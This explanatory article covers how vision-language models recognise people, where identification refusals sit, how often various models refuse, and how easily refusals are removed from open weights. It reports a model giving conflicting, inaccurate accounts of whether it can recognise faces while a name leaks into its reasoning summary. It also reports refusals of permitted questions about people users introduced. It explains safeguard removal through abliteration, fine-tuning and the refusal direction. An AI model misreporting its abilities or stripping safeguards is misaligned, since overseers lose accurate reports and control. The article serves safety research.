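# Open-weight vision-language models and the removal of person-identification safeguards

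## What does it mean for an AI model to identify a person, and where does the refusal sit?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read receipts, explain charts and describe photographs to blind users. Some also upload a picture of a person and ask who it is. Several developers have trained or instructed their models to decline that question, a behavior called identification refusal.

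How much the refusal can achieve depends on who runs the model. A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users reach the model only through the provider's app or programming interface. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and change its weights.

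### From pixels to a name

Most current vision-language models consist of a visual encoder, a connector and a language model, according to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025). *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes how these parts process an image. The encoder divides the image into a grid of small patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch. The connector converts those lists into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted image followed by the user's question, as a single sequence, and writes an answer. In symbols, the answer is f([W·g(X), T]), where X is the image, T the question in numerical form, g the encoder, W the connector and f the language model.

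*AMALIA-VL* (2026), an open model for European Portuguese, has a typical design. Its developers joined an existing image encoder, SigLIP2, to an existing Portuguese language model with a connector of only two layers. The encoder processes each picture as a set of tiles plus a shrunken copy of the whole.

What the model has learned about faces is spread through its weights, including those of the encoder, rather than stored as a list. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) studies CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders. Developers train CLIP on captioned web images, moving the numbers for each image closer to those for its own caption and further from those for other captions. Web captions often name the people pictured, so the numbers for a face that repeatedly appears with the same name end up close to those for that name.

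The language model completes the recognition. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied where recognition happens. They used LLaVA-family models and pictures those models could already name, drawn from a collection mostly of celebrities, with some landmarks, paintings and logos. In one experiment, they ran a model on one picture and, at a chosen layer of the language model, replaced its internal state with the state from a second picture. Swaps up to the middle layers mostly made the model name the second picture, but swaps beyond layer 25 made no difference, so by then the identity had already passed from the image positions to the positions where the answer forms.

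In another experiment, the image's state was frozen as the encoder delivered it, up to layer 20. One model, built on a SigLIP encoder, still identified the subject of almost half of the pictures, and its CLIP-based sibling did so for over 30%. An older LLaVA model needed many more layers of processing. The division of work between encoder and language model therefore varies between models, and a developer who wanted to eliminate face recognition would have no single part to remove.

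In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded the internal state of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, layer by layer as it processed a photograph of the singer Jungkook. Up to about layer 30, the decoded words were unrelated to him. His name appeared around layer 34, and the name of his band, BTS, appeared in deeper layers. This happens before the model writes anything, so training it to write "I can't help with that" does not necessarily remove the name from its internal state.

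### Four tasks, two photographs

"Identify" covers at least four tasks, which two hypothetical photographs can illustrate. One shows a famous film actor on a street in a plain T-shirt. The other shows a nurse, unknown outside her town, waiting for a bus in a tunic printed with the name of her clinic.

Face verification means deciding whether two face images show the same person. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tests open models on this task by giving them two photographs and an instruction to answer yes or no. The task involves no names. The user needs a second photograph of the actor or the nurse, and a "yes" means only that the model judged both photographs to show the same person. If the second photograph came from the clinic's staff page, the user now has the nurse's name from that page, not from the model.

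Fame does affect performance on this task, though. Shahgir and colleagues gave models a reference face and four candidates, and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B picked the right one about 84% of the time for celebrities it could name, compared with 66% for artificial faces it could not. They attribute the gap to the model naming the faces where it can and comparing the names, so a verification score on celebrity faces may partly measure memory of those faces.

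Face search looks for a match to one face in a stored collection, called a gallery. *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (Route Fifty, 2018) gives the usual shorthand: verification is one-to-one and search is one-to-many. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) describes searches at NIST, the US standards institute that tests such systems, against a gallery of police mugshots of 12 million people. People are in that gallery because they were arrested, regardless of fame, so it may include the nurse and not the actor.

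When investigators use search to generate leads, they set effectively no minimum similarity, so the system returns its nearest candidates even if the person is not in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) attempts to distinguish these cases from real matches.

A vision-language model doesn't come with a gallery of stored photographs to search. If someone supplied one, a model that compares two photographs at a time would need a separate run for every stored picture, or about 26 million runs for NIST's gallery. Dedicated search systems already do this job, and the hard part is getting the collection of photographs. "What set Clearview apart is the database," the reporter Kashmir Hill said of the best-known face-search company in Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition*.

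Naming from memory, the task most people have in mind when they ask a chatbot who somebody is, relies on what the model learned in training and uses no database. It is more likely to work for the actor than for the nurse. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online. The test suite *FaceXBench* (2025) accordingly scores celebrity identification separately from face recognition.

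Contextual identification relies on clothing, tattoos, signs, captions or setting. The nurse is easier to identify this way than the actor, because her tunic narrows the possibilities to the staff of one clinic, and the model can read her name if she wears a legible badge. The actor's T-shirt provides no useful clues. Contextual clues can also be misleading. Cohen and colleagues point out that a model could mistake a football fan in a team shirt for a player.

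*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) examined how four models answer factual questions about things shown in pictures. In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had misrecognised the thing itself. Clues that pointed to the particular thing helped where general descriptions of the image did not, and once the models had the name, they answered most of the questions correctly. The experiments concern things in pictures generally, but they suggest why a refusal that withholds only a person's name still withholds a lot of information.

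### Why a model with no database cannot name a stranger

To name the nurse from a picture of her face, a model needs something that links her face to her name. That link can come from training, from something visible in the picture, from the user's message, or from an outside source such as a search tool. Without the last three, the model has only its training. If her face and name never appeared together in the training data, nothing in the weights favours her name over anyone else's, and any name the model gives will be a guess.

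Hintersdorf and colleagues tested this by training CLIP models on 2.8 million captioned images, to which they had added captioned pictures of 100 actors. They kept another 100 actors out of the training data, using face recognition to check for stray pictures. They then showed the models up to 30 photographs of each actor and had them choose the best-fitting name for each photograph from a list of 1,000, repeating this with 21 wordings. They counted an actor as recognised if a model chose the right name more often than any other under at least one wording. With 75 training pictures per person, the models recognised more than 95% of the actors in the training data and fewer than 1.8% of those kept out.

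The test was easier than a chatbot's task, because the right name was always on the list and a chatbot has to produce it unaided. Even so, the models almost never matched an actor who was absent from their training data. The researchers used only celebrities, to respect the privacy of everyone else, but the argument still applies to the nurse because the two groups differed in whether they appeared in the training data, not in fame.

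For the same reason, a model may also recognise a private person. With 10 captioned pictures per person among the 2.8 million, the models recognised about two people in three. With a single picture per person, one of the models recognised about a quarter. These rates probably overstate what a user could get from one snapshot and an open question, because the test used a list of names and 30 photographs. But a model could still recognise a nurse whose captioned portrait appears on several local news sites.

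A model can also give a confident answer without recognizing the person. Shahgir and colleagues asked InternVL3.5-14B, another open model, to name 21 very famous people from four pictures each. It was reliable for only two, Barack Obama and Donald Trump. For most of the others it gave other people's names, so a user who asked it about the nurse might well get the name of an unrelated person.

Users can supply the information a model lacks to identify a person. *ReCoG* (2026) describes models' knowledge as mostly generic, meaning that they recognise a dog but not the user's own dog. *Yo'LLaVA* (2024) shows how to teach a model one particular person or object from a handful of pictures, after which it can say that the man in a new photograph is the user's friend. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* warned in 2023 that people could use GPT-4 to try to identify private individuals if they added outside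 data.

### Where a developer can block identification

A developer or provider can step in at six points between the collection of training data and the answer on the screen.

| Layer | How it blocks "who is this?" | What happens when someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer removes names from captions, or leaves out pictures of named people | Travels, as an absence of knowledge |
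| Trained refusal | Further training teaches the model to decline | Travels, but the new holder can alter it |
| System prompt | A standing instruction, placed ahead of each conversation, tells the model not to name people | Stays with the provider; any published copy is optional |
| Input and output filters | Separate software blurs faces or stops answers that contain a name | Stay with the provider; any published copy is optional |
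| Account rules | The provider monitors use and suspends offenders | Stay with the provider |
| Licence | Legal terms forbid certain uses | The text travels, but it has no effect on what the model computes |

The collection that Hintersdorf and colleagues started from shows how identification can be limited at the data layer. Its makers had replaced names in the captions with general words, such as "actor" for a celebrity. A model trained on these captions can learn to connect a face with a profession, but the captions don't include the person's name.

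Developers add trained refusals on top of what a model has already learned. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that reads images, the company first trained the model to predict the next word on a large body of text and images, then used human ratings to steer its answers. It also added safety training and separate system-level protections. In its own tests, OpenAI could get the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people and could reduce its accuracy on them to 0%. The accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so a model that recognised nobody and guessed would have scored around 20%. The zero score therefore suggests that the model declined to choose, but doesn't show whether it could have chosen correctly.

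A model's refusal to identify someone can look the same as an inability to do so. OpenAI used photographs of employees to stand in for private and semi-private people, and a model that declines to name an obscure employee may not be able to identify them anyway. For three of four pictures of Jackie Chan, InternVL3.5 responded that it could not identify him, and for the fourth it gave another man's name, which looks more like inability than refusal.

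Refusals also do not follow the boundaries between the four tasks. Understanding AI reported that the public version of GPT-4 declined to name even famous people and also declined to say whether two images showed the same person. A single policy therefore covered both naming a person, which depends on memory, and comparing two images, which does not require a name.

Filters can alter or remove an image before the model processes it. In 2023, according to The Decoder, OpenAI masked faces in uploaded images, Microsoft's Bing Chat told users it would blur faces, and Google's Bard deleted pictures of people. Each company could enforce this because every picture passed through its own service. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer doesn't send the picture to a company, and can choose whether to install a filter or keep a recommended system prompt.

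That leaves the data and the trained refusal as the only technical layers inside the file, and its new owner can modify both. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Abliteration edits a model's weights to suppress its tendency to refuse, without retraining it. Either can weaken a refusal, but abliteration teaches the model no new faces, so the model may give the actor's name but still can't give the nurse's, which it never learned. Fine-tuning can add names, as Shahgir and colleagues did with invented names for abstract shapes, but somebody must already have the nurse's photograph with her name attached to add hers.

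## Which models refuse to identify people, and how consistently?

In September 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4V, its image-reading version of GPT-4, refused more than 98% of requests to identify people and had an accuracy of 0%. The company had tested the model on celebrities from two public photo collections, members of the US Congress, and its own employees.

OpenAI designed GPT-4V to refuse to name people, compare their faces, state their age or race, or draw conclusions that a picture can't support, such as what job a woman in a photograph has. The company described its refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect". It left some policy questions open, including whether a model should identify public figures such as Alan Turing, and whether blind users, some of whom wanted to know what the people around them looked like, should get special consideration.

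OpenAI also sampled prompts from a three-month trial with more than a thousand users. A fifth of the prompts asked for general explanations or descriptions of an image. That category included "Who is this?" along with "what" and "where" questions, so the share of prompts that asked who someone was is unclear.

In its apps, Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a system prompt that included the line "Claude always responds as if it is completely face blind" (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). The prompt barred Claude from naming anyone in a picture or hinting that it recognised them. If the user supplied a name, Claude could discuss the person with that name but was not to confirm that the picture showed them.

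The words "as if" suggest that Anthropic was holding back an ability, though the same instruction would also stop a model from guessing wrongly. The instruction applied only in Anthropic's own apps and not to developers using the API, which made Willison wonder whether Claude could do more with faces there. Someone using the app can't tell whether a refusal comes from the prompt or from training, because the difference appears only when the model runs without the prompt.

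### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish now

OpenAI (2025) still published results for person identification in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. It reported that it trained its reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, to refuse requests to identify a person from an image. On ordinary requests, o3, o4-mini and the older o1 all scored 1.00. On adversarial requests, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77. If these scores are the share of requests that each model handled as intended, o1 failed on almost one adversarial request in four and o3 on one in twenty. The newer models did better on the adversarial requests, but OpenAI didn't describe those requests or say how many there were.

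The image sections of two OpenAI system cards from 2026 contain no test of person identification. In the image section of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, OpenAI explained that it had removed two older tests, on illicit behavior and attack planning, because it now measured those harms elsewhere. It didn't mention person identification. The table of image results in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT's models, covers only hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content.

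OpenAI may still have the policy, and may even still run the test. Both cards say that OpenAI replaced some of its older tests of harmful text because they had become too easy. It may have dropped this test for the same reason, since three models score 1.00 on it. But the adversarial version was not too easy in 2025, and without it outsiders have no current figure for how reliably the models refuse.

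Anthropic's published instructions have changed as well. The full prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, has no rule about faces. The closest instruction is not to use a name the user hasn't given, including one inferred from an email address or username, and it appears in a passage on factual reliability that doesn't mention pictures. The prompt also lists an "image_reminder" among the messages Anthropic may send to Claude when a classifier, a separate program that looks for sensitive content, flags something in the conversation. It doesn't give the reminder's wording.

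Claude may therefore still refuse because of its training, the reminder, or both. In 2026, Anthropic's developer guidance on image input still described Claude as refusing to name people in images. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), the prompts in its apps still don't apply to the programming interface. The rule that Willison read in the prompt in 2024 is no longer there, so anyone who wants to know how Claude treats faces today has to test it.

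### Open and closed models on the same questions

Outside researchers have compared models from several companies, including Google and Meta. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well more than 50 open and closed models could piece together private information about a person. To avoid exposing real people, they invented 40 people, each with a written profile and ten images, such as a portrait, a fingerprint, an identity card, a medical report or a vehicle licence. The details match across each person's set. They used another 1,119 images, some from public datasets and some synthetic, for simpler questions. The questions are in English and Chinese.

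Four of the nine tasks test perception. The model has to spot direct identifiers such as names and faces, spot indirect ones such as a health condition, copy out private details exactly, and mark where they are in the image. The other five test what the researchers call privacy reasoning:

- deciding whether different images belong to the same person
- inferring one detail about a person from another
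- following a chain of several such steps
- matching known details to the right person across several samples
- connecting a text with a picture of the person it describes

One example chain starts with a medical report with a particular examination date. The model has to read the patient's name on the report, find the vehicle licence issued in that name and copy the address from it. This would let a user connect a hospital visit to the patient's home address.

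The people in MultiPriv are fictional, so no model can have learned their names in training, and the material given to the model contains the information needed for a correct answer. MultiPriv therefore mostly measures contextual identification, with some comparison of images. It can't show whether a model would name a real person, such as an actor, from a photograph.

The researchers counted a refusal as a failure because a model that refuses reveals nothing. For several models, they also calculated a second score using only the questions each model answered. The table gives both scores for the reasoning tasks. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the lowest and highest scores the model could have reached if it had answered every question. The lowest score assumes it would have got every refused question wrong, and the highest assumes it would have got them all right.

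| Model | Access | Refused | Score with refusals as failures | Accuracy on answered questions | Possible score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | open | 1% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | open | 0% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84–0.85 |
| QvQ-72B (Alibaba) | open | 9% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.63–0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | closed | 4% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83–0.87 |
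| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | closed | 39% | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56–0.95 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | closed | 45% | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.46–0.91 |

GPT-5's overall score was about half of Qwen3-VL's, but it was slightly more accurate on the questions it answered. Sun and colleagues conclude that strong refusal behavior can hide substantial ability, which fits the results for the two OpenAI models.

It is less certain how much ability GPT-5's refusals hide, because it answered only some of the questions. If it mostly refused hard ones, 0.91 overstates its ability. Its refusal rate varied widely by task. In English it refused only 11% of the questions that connect text with pictures, and it got all the others right. That task was easy for most models, and half of the 18 in the reasoning results scored 0.963 on it. GPT-5 refused 93% of the questions in one of the two single-step tasks, almost certainly the one that involves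 inferring one detail from another, on which it scored 0.012. Those figures imply that it was right on only about one in six of the few questions it answered, whereas the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.938 on the whole task. GPT-5 may have been worse at these questions, or its few answers may have been evasions that didn't count as refusals. Either way, we can't assume that it would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered.

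That task is almost certainly the one GPT-5 refused 93% of the time, although the published refusal table assigns the 93% to the other single-step task, deciding whether images belong to the same person. GPT-5 scored 0.575 on that task, which is impossible if it refused 93% of the questions and refusals count as failures, so the two columns are probably swapped. Even with the columns switched back, GPT-5's refused and correct shares on the Chinese version of that task add up to more than 100%. The refusal rates for single tasks are therefore approximate, but errors of this size couldn't explain the gap between GPT-5's 45% and Qwen3-VL's 1%.

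### How a refusal changes with effort and language

GPT-5 refused more often when it was set to reason more before answering, a setting that users and developers can adjust. Sun and colleagues found that it declined about 30% of the reasoning questions at low effort, 50% at medium effort and 68% at high effort. (The table above gives 45% for medium effort because the 50% comes from a separate calculation.) They interpret the increase as more privacy-aware behavior.

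Outright refusal explains only part of GPT-5's drop from 0.46 at medium effort to 0.10 at high effort. At high effort it still answered about a third of the questions, so a score of 0.10 means that it got only about a third of those answers right, compared with around nine in ten at medium effort. Partial answers that withheld the decisive detail may also have lowered the score.

More reasoning did not have this effect on the open Qwen3-VL models. The versions that reason before answering scored about 0.87 at all three sizes, against 0.83 to 0.85 for the versions that answer directly. These models had no trained reluctance to identify people, so the extra reasoning made them better at the task. The smallest model, with 4 billion weights, scored within 0.003 of the one with 32 billion, so a person who wants this ability doesn't need a large computer to run it.

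Refusals also depended on the language of the question. At medium effort, GPT-5 refused 43% of the English reasoning questions and 56% of the Chinese ones. At low effort, it refused 35% in English and 24% in Chinese. When asked to spot direct identifiers such as names and faces, it refused 29% of the time in English and less than 1% in Chinese. A deliberate privacy policy is unlikely to produce these differences, which Sun and colleagues attribute to uneven safety training.

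Some refusals may have little to do with privacy. Phi-3-vision, an older open model from Microsoft, refused 96% of the Chinese questions about direct identifiers but none of the English ones, on which it scored 0.049 out of 1. A model this weak at the task may be refusing because it can't interpret the question.

Closed models differ from one another almost as much as they differ from open ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.81 on the reasoning tasks, close to the open models. It refused mainly on one task, again probably the inference of one detail from another, where it refused 36% of the time in English and 14% in Chinese. It refused 8% or less on the other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 4% overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score of the closed models, slightly below GPT-5, but it refused at most 8% on any English task and more than 13% on only one Chinese task. Most of its low score must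 come from wrong or incomplete answers, so the score is not evidence of a safeguard.

### Refusals about people the user has introduced

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) came across identification refusals in *MMPB*, a study of how well models adapt to individual users. A user introduces a person, pet, object or fictional character with either a short description or a few pictures, then asks about a new image, for example whether the same person is in it or which activity that person would enjoy. The researchers replaced every name with a meaningless placeholder, so a model never needed to know who anyone really was. They tested 23 models on about 10,000 questions.

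Without any intervening conversation, closed models recognised animals and objects slightly better on average than open ones (73% against 69% for animals, 79% against 76% for objects). They did worse with people, at 69% against 74%, and much worse on questions about a person's preferences, at 37% against 53%. Individual closed models varied a great deal around these averages, but the drop specifically for people suggests that something other than visual ability was involved.

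Kim and colleagues then searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. Every closed model except Google's Gemini gave evasive answers about people, and the most evasive did so on up to 2,237 of 7,501 questions, or about 30%. This count is probably too low because the researchers didn't include answers that described what was visible without answering the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave such answers more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tended to refuse openly.

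These refusals stopped models from answering questions about people the user had just introduced under a made-up label. Answering would not have revealed a stranger's name, but it would have required the model to compare faces, which OpenAI's 2023 policy also ruled out. A rule that covers face comparison will sometimes hinder people who are sorting family photographs.

One open model, InternVL2.5-78B, refused to identify or recognise people in images, as the closed models did. Kim and colleagues note that this model, the largest in its family, was the only one with a public chatbot, and suggest that extra safety filters may have played a role. If they ran the downloaded weights, though, a filter on the chatbot's website couldn't have affected the answers, so the developers must have trained the refusal into the model. The later InternVL3.5 models refused no more than 5% of the questions on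 any of MultiPriv's reasoning tasks. The two tests use different questions, so this doesn't prove that the developers dropped the refusal, but it does show that a refusal in one generation of an open model doesn't guarantee one in the next.

Neither team tested xAI's Grok. In both tests, Google's faster Gemini models rarely declined questions about people, whereas in 2023 Google's Bard chatbot deleted pictures with people in them. But those questions were about a person the user had introduced or an invented person's documents, so neither result shows that Gemini would name a stranger.

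### Open models with almost no refusal to remove

In the MultiPriv results, Qwen3-VL, Llama 4, InternVL3.5, MiniCPM-V 4.5 and Phi-4-multimodal each refused no more than 5% of the questions on any reasoning task, in either language, and on many tasks they refused none. Altering these models' weights would therefore remove few refusals on these tasks. A person who wants to link documents and pictures to an individual can download one of the models and ask. Qwen3-VL refused only 1% of the questions, so abliteration could raise its score by about one percentage point at most.

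There is less evidence on whether models name faces from memory, but it suggests the same pattern. In the experiments in the previous section, several open models named celebrities or guessed wrongly. A model that links an address to a name on a document might still refuse when asked only "who is this?", because developers can train the two behaviors separately. Neither MultiPriv nor MMPB includes that question about a real stranger.

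A few open models refused more often. GLM-4.1V, from the Chinese company Zhipu, refused up to 11% of the questions on some tasks. DeepSeek-VL2 refused up to 17% of questions in Chinese and almost none in English. QvQ-72B refused 37% of the Chinese questions that asked it to match details to the right person, and none of the English ones. Users could often have avoided QvQ's refusals in Chinese by asking in English, without changing the weights.

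DeepSeek-VL2 scored 0.39 on the reasoning tasks, the lowest of any model in the results. It refused only 8% of the Chinese chain questions but completed just 12% of the steps, so it mostly failed because the task was too hard for it. A low score therefore doesn't make a model safe by design. A better model from the same developer would lose the protection this inability provides, even if nobody removed a safeguard.

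These findings apply to models from 2025 and earlier. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested Google's Gemma or Moonshot AI's Kimi, and GLM-4.1V has since had several successors. Developers may have added identification refusals to newer models. A test of an altered model therefore needs a record of how the original behaves. If the original already answered nearly every request, the alteration doesn't explain why the altered version does too.

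### When the clue isn't in the face

A model that refuses to identify people by their faces may still name them from other evidence, such as the nurse's badge in the earlier example. The model reads a badge the same way it reads a receipt or a street sign, and training it never to read out names would break many ordinary uses, from business cards to captions. It is hard for a developer to let the model read the badge but stop it from using the badge to answer "who is this?"

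In MultiPriv, models refused on average about 3% of requests to copy out private details and 4% of requests to connect a text with a picture of a person. Claude Sonnet 4 refused none of the requests to connect a text with a picture in either language, and scored 0.96 on them in English and 0.94 in Chinese. Even GPT-5, which refused many other requests, answered most of these. Of the reasoning tasks, models were least likely to refuse the one in which text and image together point to a person.

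The models were much more accurate with details from identity documents than with details about places and journeys. When Sun and colleagues asked for exact details, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 78% of those from English identity documents correctly and GPT-5 gave 69%. For landmarks, road signs, flights and similar clues, the figures were 7% and 4%, and no model exceeded 23%. The scoring accepted only exact matches, so it probably understates what a person could learn from a nearly correct answer. Printed text is still by far the more revealing clue, so a model can extract much more from a photo of a nurse with a legible badge than from one of her at a recognisable bus stop.

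Web search can make up for part of this weakness. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini can crop an image and search the web while they work on an answer. A model with these tools can identify someone without having memorized their face or name, for example by reading the name of an event on a banner and looking up who spoke there. The 2025 person-identification scores for these two models don't show how often that happens, because OpenAI published a single score for each level of difficulty and didn't separate identification by face from identification by context.

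In an informal test in 2026, one user showed Claude Opus 4.6 pictures of five public figures and asked who they were. Three pictures contained clues beyond the face, such as distinctive tattoos, a conference setting or another person's clothing, while the other two contained almost none. The model gave a name in its answer for one of the three pictures with clues. For the other two pictures with clues, it withheld the name in its answer, but a name appeared in the summary of its reasoning that the app displays next to the answer. No name appeared in either place for the two pictures with almost no clues.

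Five pictures are too few to establish the user's conclusion that the model relied on context rather than on faces. The user didn't show the same person with and without the clues, and the five people differ in how famous they are. The wording of the requests also varied, and in the one case where the model named the person, the request had presented identification as a matter of that person's safety. The model might have recognised some of the faces and then cited the clues as a more acceptable reason. A summary without a name also doesn't prove that the model hadn't identified the person, since the work on Gemma 3 described earlier found a singer's name in the model's internal state before it had written anything. A proper test would crop or blur the clues in half of the pictures, use many people of similar fame and ask the same question each time.

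The pilot does show that a model can refuse to identify someone in its final answer while a name appears elsewhere on the screen. Refusal rates normally score only final answers, so they can count a response as a successful refusal even when the user has learned the name.

The model also gave conflicting reasons for refusing. It sometimes cited policy and sometimes claimed that it couldn't recognise faces at all, and in one conversation it did both. Users can't tell from these explanations whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard is blocking its use.

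## How easily is a trained refusal lost once the weights are public?

A trained refusal stays in a downloaded model until someone changes the weights, which takes much less effort than building the model. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones. They add that a developer can't recall the weights after release or ensure that users install a corrected version.

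Before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, OpenAI tested whether retraining could remove their refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of reporting how often a model refuses in its released form, because a determined attacker would retrain it first. They trained a copy of gpt-oss to comply with requests that the original refused. The copy refused almost nothing and kept its performance on general tests, such as a set of difficult science questions.

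In one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that the researchers had trained both to comply and to do better at biology scored above human experts. Some of that gain came from the extra biology training, but the original zero did not measure what the model knew. GPT-4V's zero scores on faces may also reflect refusal rather than inability, both in OpenAI's own tests and on the celebrity questions in *MME* (2023), a test suite for vision-language models.

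Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions, but that budget also covered an ambitious attempt to improve the model's skills in biology and hacking. The number of modified models in circulation suggests that hobbyists can afford to suppress refusals when that is their only goal.

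### Learned last, on top of what the model knows

A vision-language model has usually learned which faces go with which names before developers train it to refuse. Refusal training changes how likely the model is to give each reply, and it can do so without erasing those associations.

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) showed that it takes little training to add refusals to a vision-language model. They took models that answered most harmful requests and fine-tuned them on about 3,000 questions and answers based on 2,000 images, along with 5,000 ordinary examples. For one model, LLaVA-1.5, this took less than an hour on two data-centre processors. Afterwards, the model answered 1% of harmful requests about harmless pictures, down from 87%, and its average score on ordinary image tests rose slightly, from 61.4 to 62.8. This suggests that a model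 can learn to refuse without losing much of its ability to interpret images, though the average covers many skills and doesn't show whether face recognition changed.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training in Llama 2 and Gemma models acts mostly on the first few tokens, or word pieces, of a reply. A reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, so a small change at the start can determine whether the model refuses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method whose effect between the 20th and 100th tokens is nearly three times as strong as that of a standard method. That should make a refusal harder to get around with clever wording, but someone who has the weights can still retrain the model.

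The image encoder can stay unchanged throughout, and the CLIP experiments by Hintersdorf and colleagues showed that encoders alone can link faces to names. If someone suppresses the refusal in the language model, the encoder still supplies the same information about the picture, and the language model still has the names it learned.

### Refusals lost by accident

Refusals can weaken even when nobody is trying to remove them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though the effect was smaller than with harmful examples. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes this as a form of forgetting. The new training adjusts weights that also support the refusals, and the new examples don't reinforce them.

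Building a vision-language model can itself cause this kind of loss. Developers often start with a language model that already refuses harmful requests, then train it further to answer questions about pictures. Zong and colleagues gave the same text-only questions to language models before and after this step. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer.

| Vision-language model | Unsafe questions answered before vision training | After vision training | After vision training on cleaned data |
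|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion weights | 9.5% | 26.5% | 22.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion weights | 5.5% | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 3.0% | 16.5% | not tested |

The cleaned data left out examples that an automated filter had flagged as harmful, including 247 in LLaVA's training data. Removing them reduced the loss of refusals, and almost eliminated it in the larger LLaVA model on this test. But both LLaVA models still answered more unsafe questions than the language models they came from, so the harmful examples explain only part of the loss.

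These are old models, but later work finds similar effects in other kinds of system. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning three models that process sound on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers specially selected the recordings, so 87% is a worst case rather than a typical result.

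Further training on harmless examples doesn't necessarily repair the damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that had learned harmful behavior from a narrow set of examples received such training. In one example, its answer to a general question about a picture became less harmful but was still judgmental and relied on stereotypes.

A shop that adapts an open model to describe its stock could weaken the model's refusal to name people in photographs, because the shop's training examples do not reinforce that refusal. The staff may not notice, since they have no reason to check for it.

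### A small part of the model's internal activity

As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can treat this list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to particular behaviors. Earlier studies of language models found a single direction closely tied to refusal. The model is more likely to refuse when the point lies further along that direction.

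In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether this direction also represents the model's judgment that a request is harmful. They compared the internal states of three open language models at the end of the user's request and just before the reply, focusing on harmful requests the models had accepted and harmless ones they had refused. When a model accepted a harmful request, its state at the end of the request still resembled its state for other harmful requests, but just before the reply it resembled the state for requests the model was going to answer.

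In a second experiment, which tested cause and effect, the researchers asked the models whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. The models tended to say that they could when their internal state was shifted in the direction associated with harm, but tended to answer "no", which meant calling the request harmless, when it was shifted in the direction associated with refusal. The refusal direction therefore seems to control the form of the models' replies more than their judgment of whether a request is harmful.

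Zhao and colleagues also examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The fine-tuning changed the models' replies but had little effect on their internal signal of harm. It seems plausible that a person's name, which is also information inside the model, would survive such fine-tuning too, though their experiments didn't test that.

A smaller experiment in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports the link between this direction and refusals, using 40 harmful requests for each of three model families. Suppressing the refusal direction led to more unsafe replies in the Gemma and Qwen models. Strengthening it in other versions of the models, which had weaker refusals, reduced unsafe replies in all three families. In the Llama model, however, suppressing the direction led to fewer unsafe replies, partly because nine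 of the 40 replies were repetitive or off topic, compared with one before the change. Refusal depends on a small part of a model's activity that isn't fully separate from the rest.

### How common modified models are

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is a census of models deliberately modified to weaken or remove their safety behavior. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and counts 3,471 such models on a large hosting site, from at least 1,055 producers. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies, most of them easier to run on ordinary computers. Excluding copies, about 89 new models appeared each month until late 2025 and about 338 a month after that.

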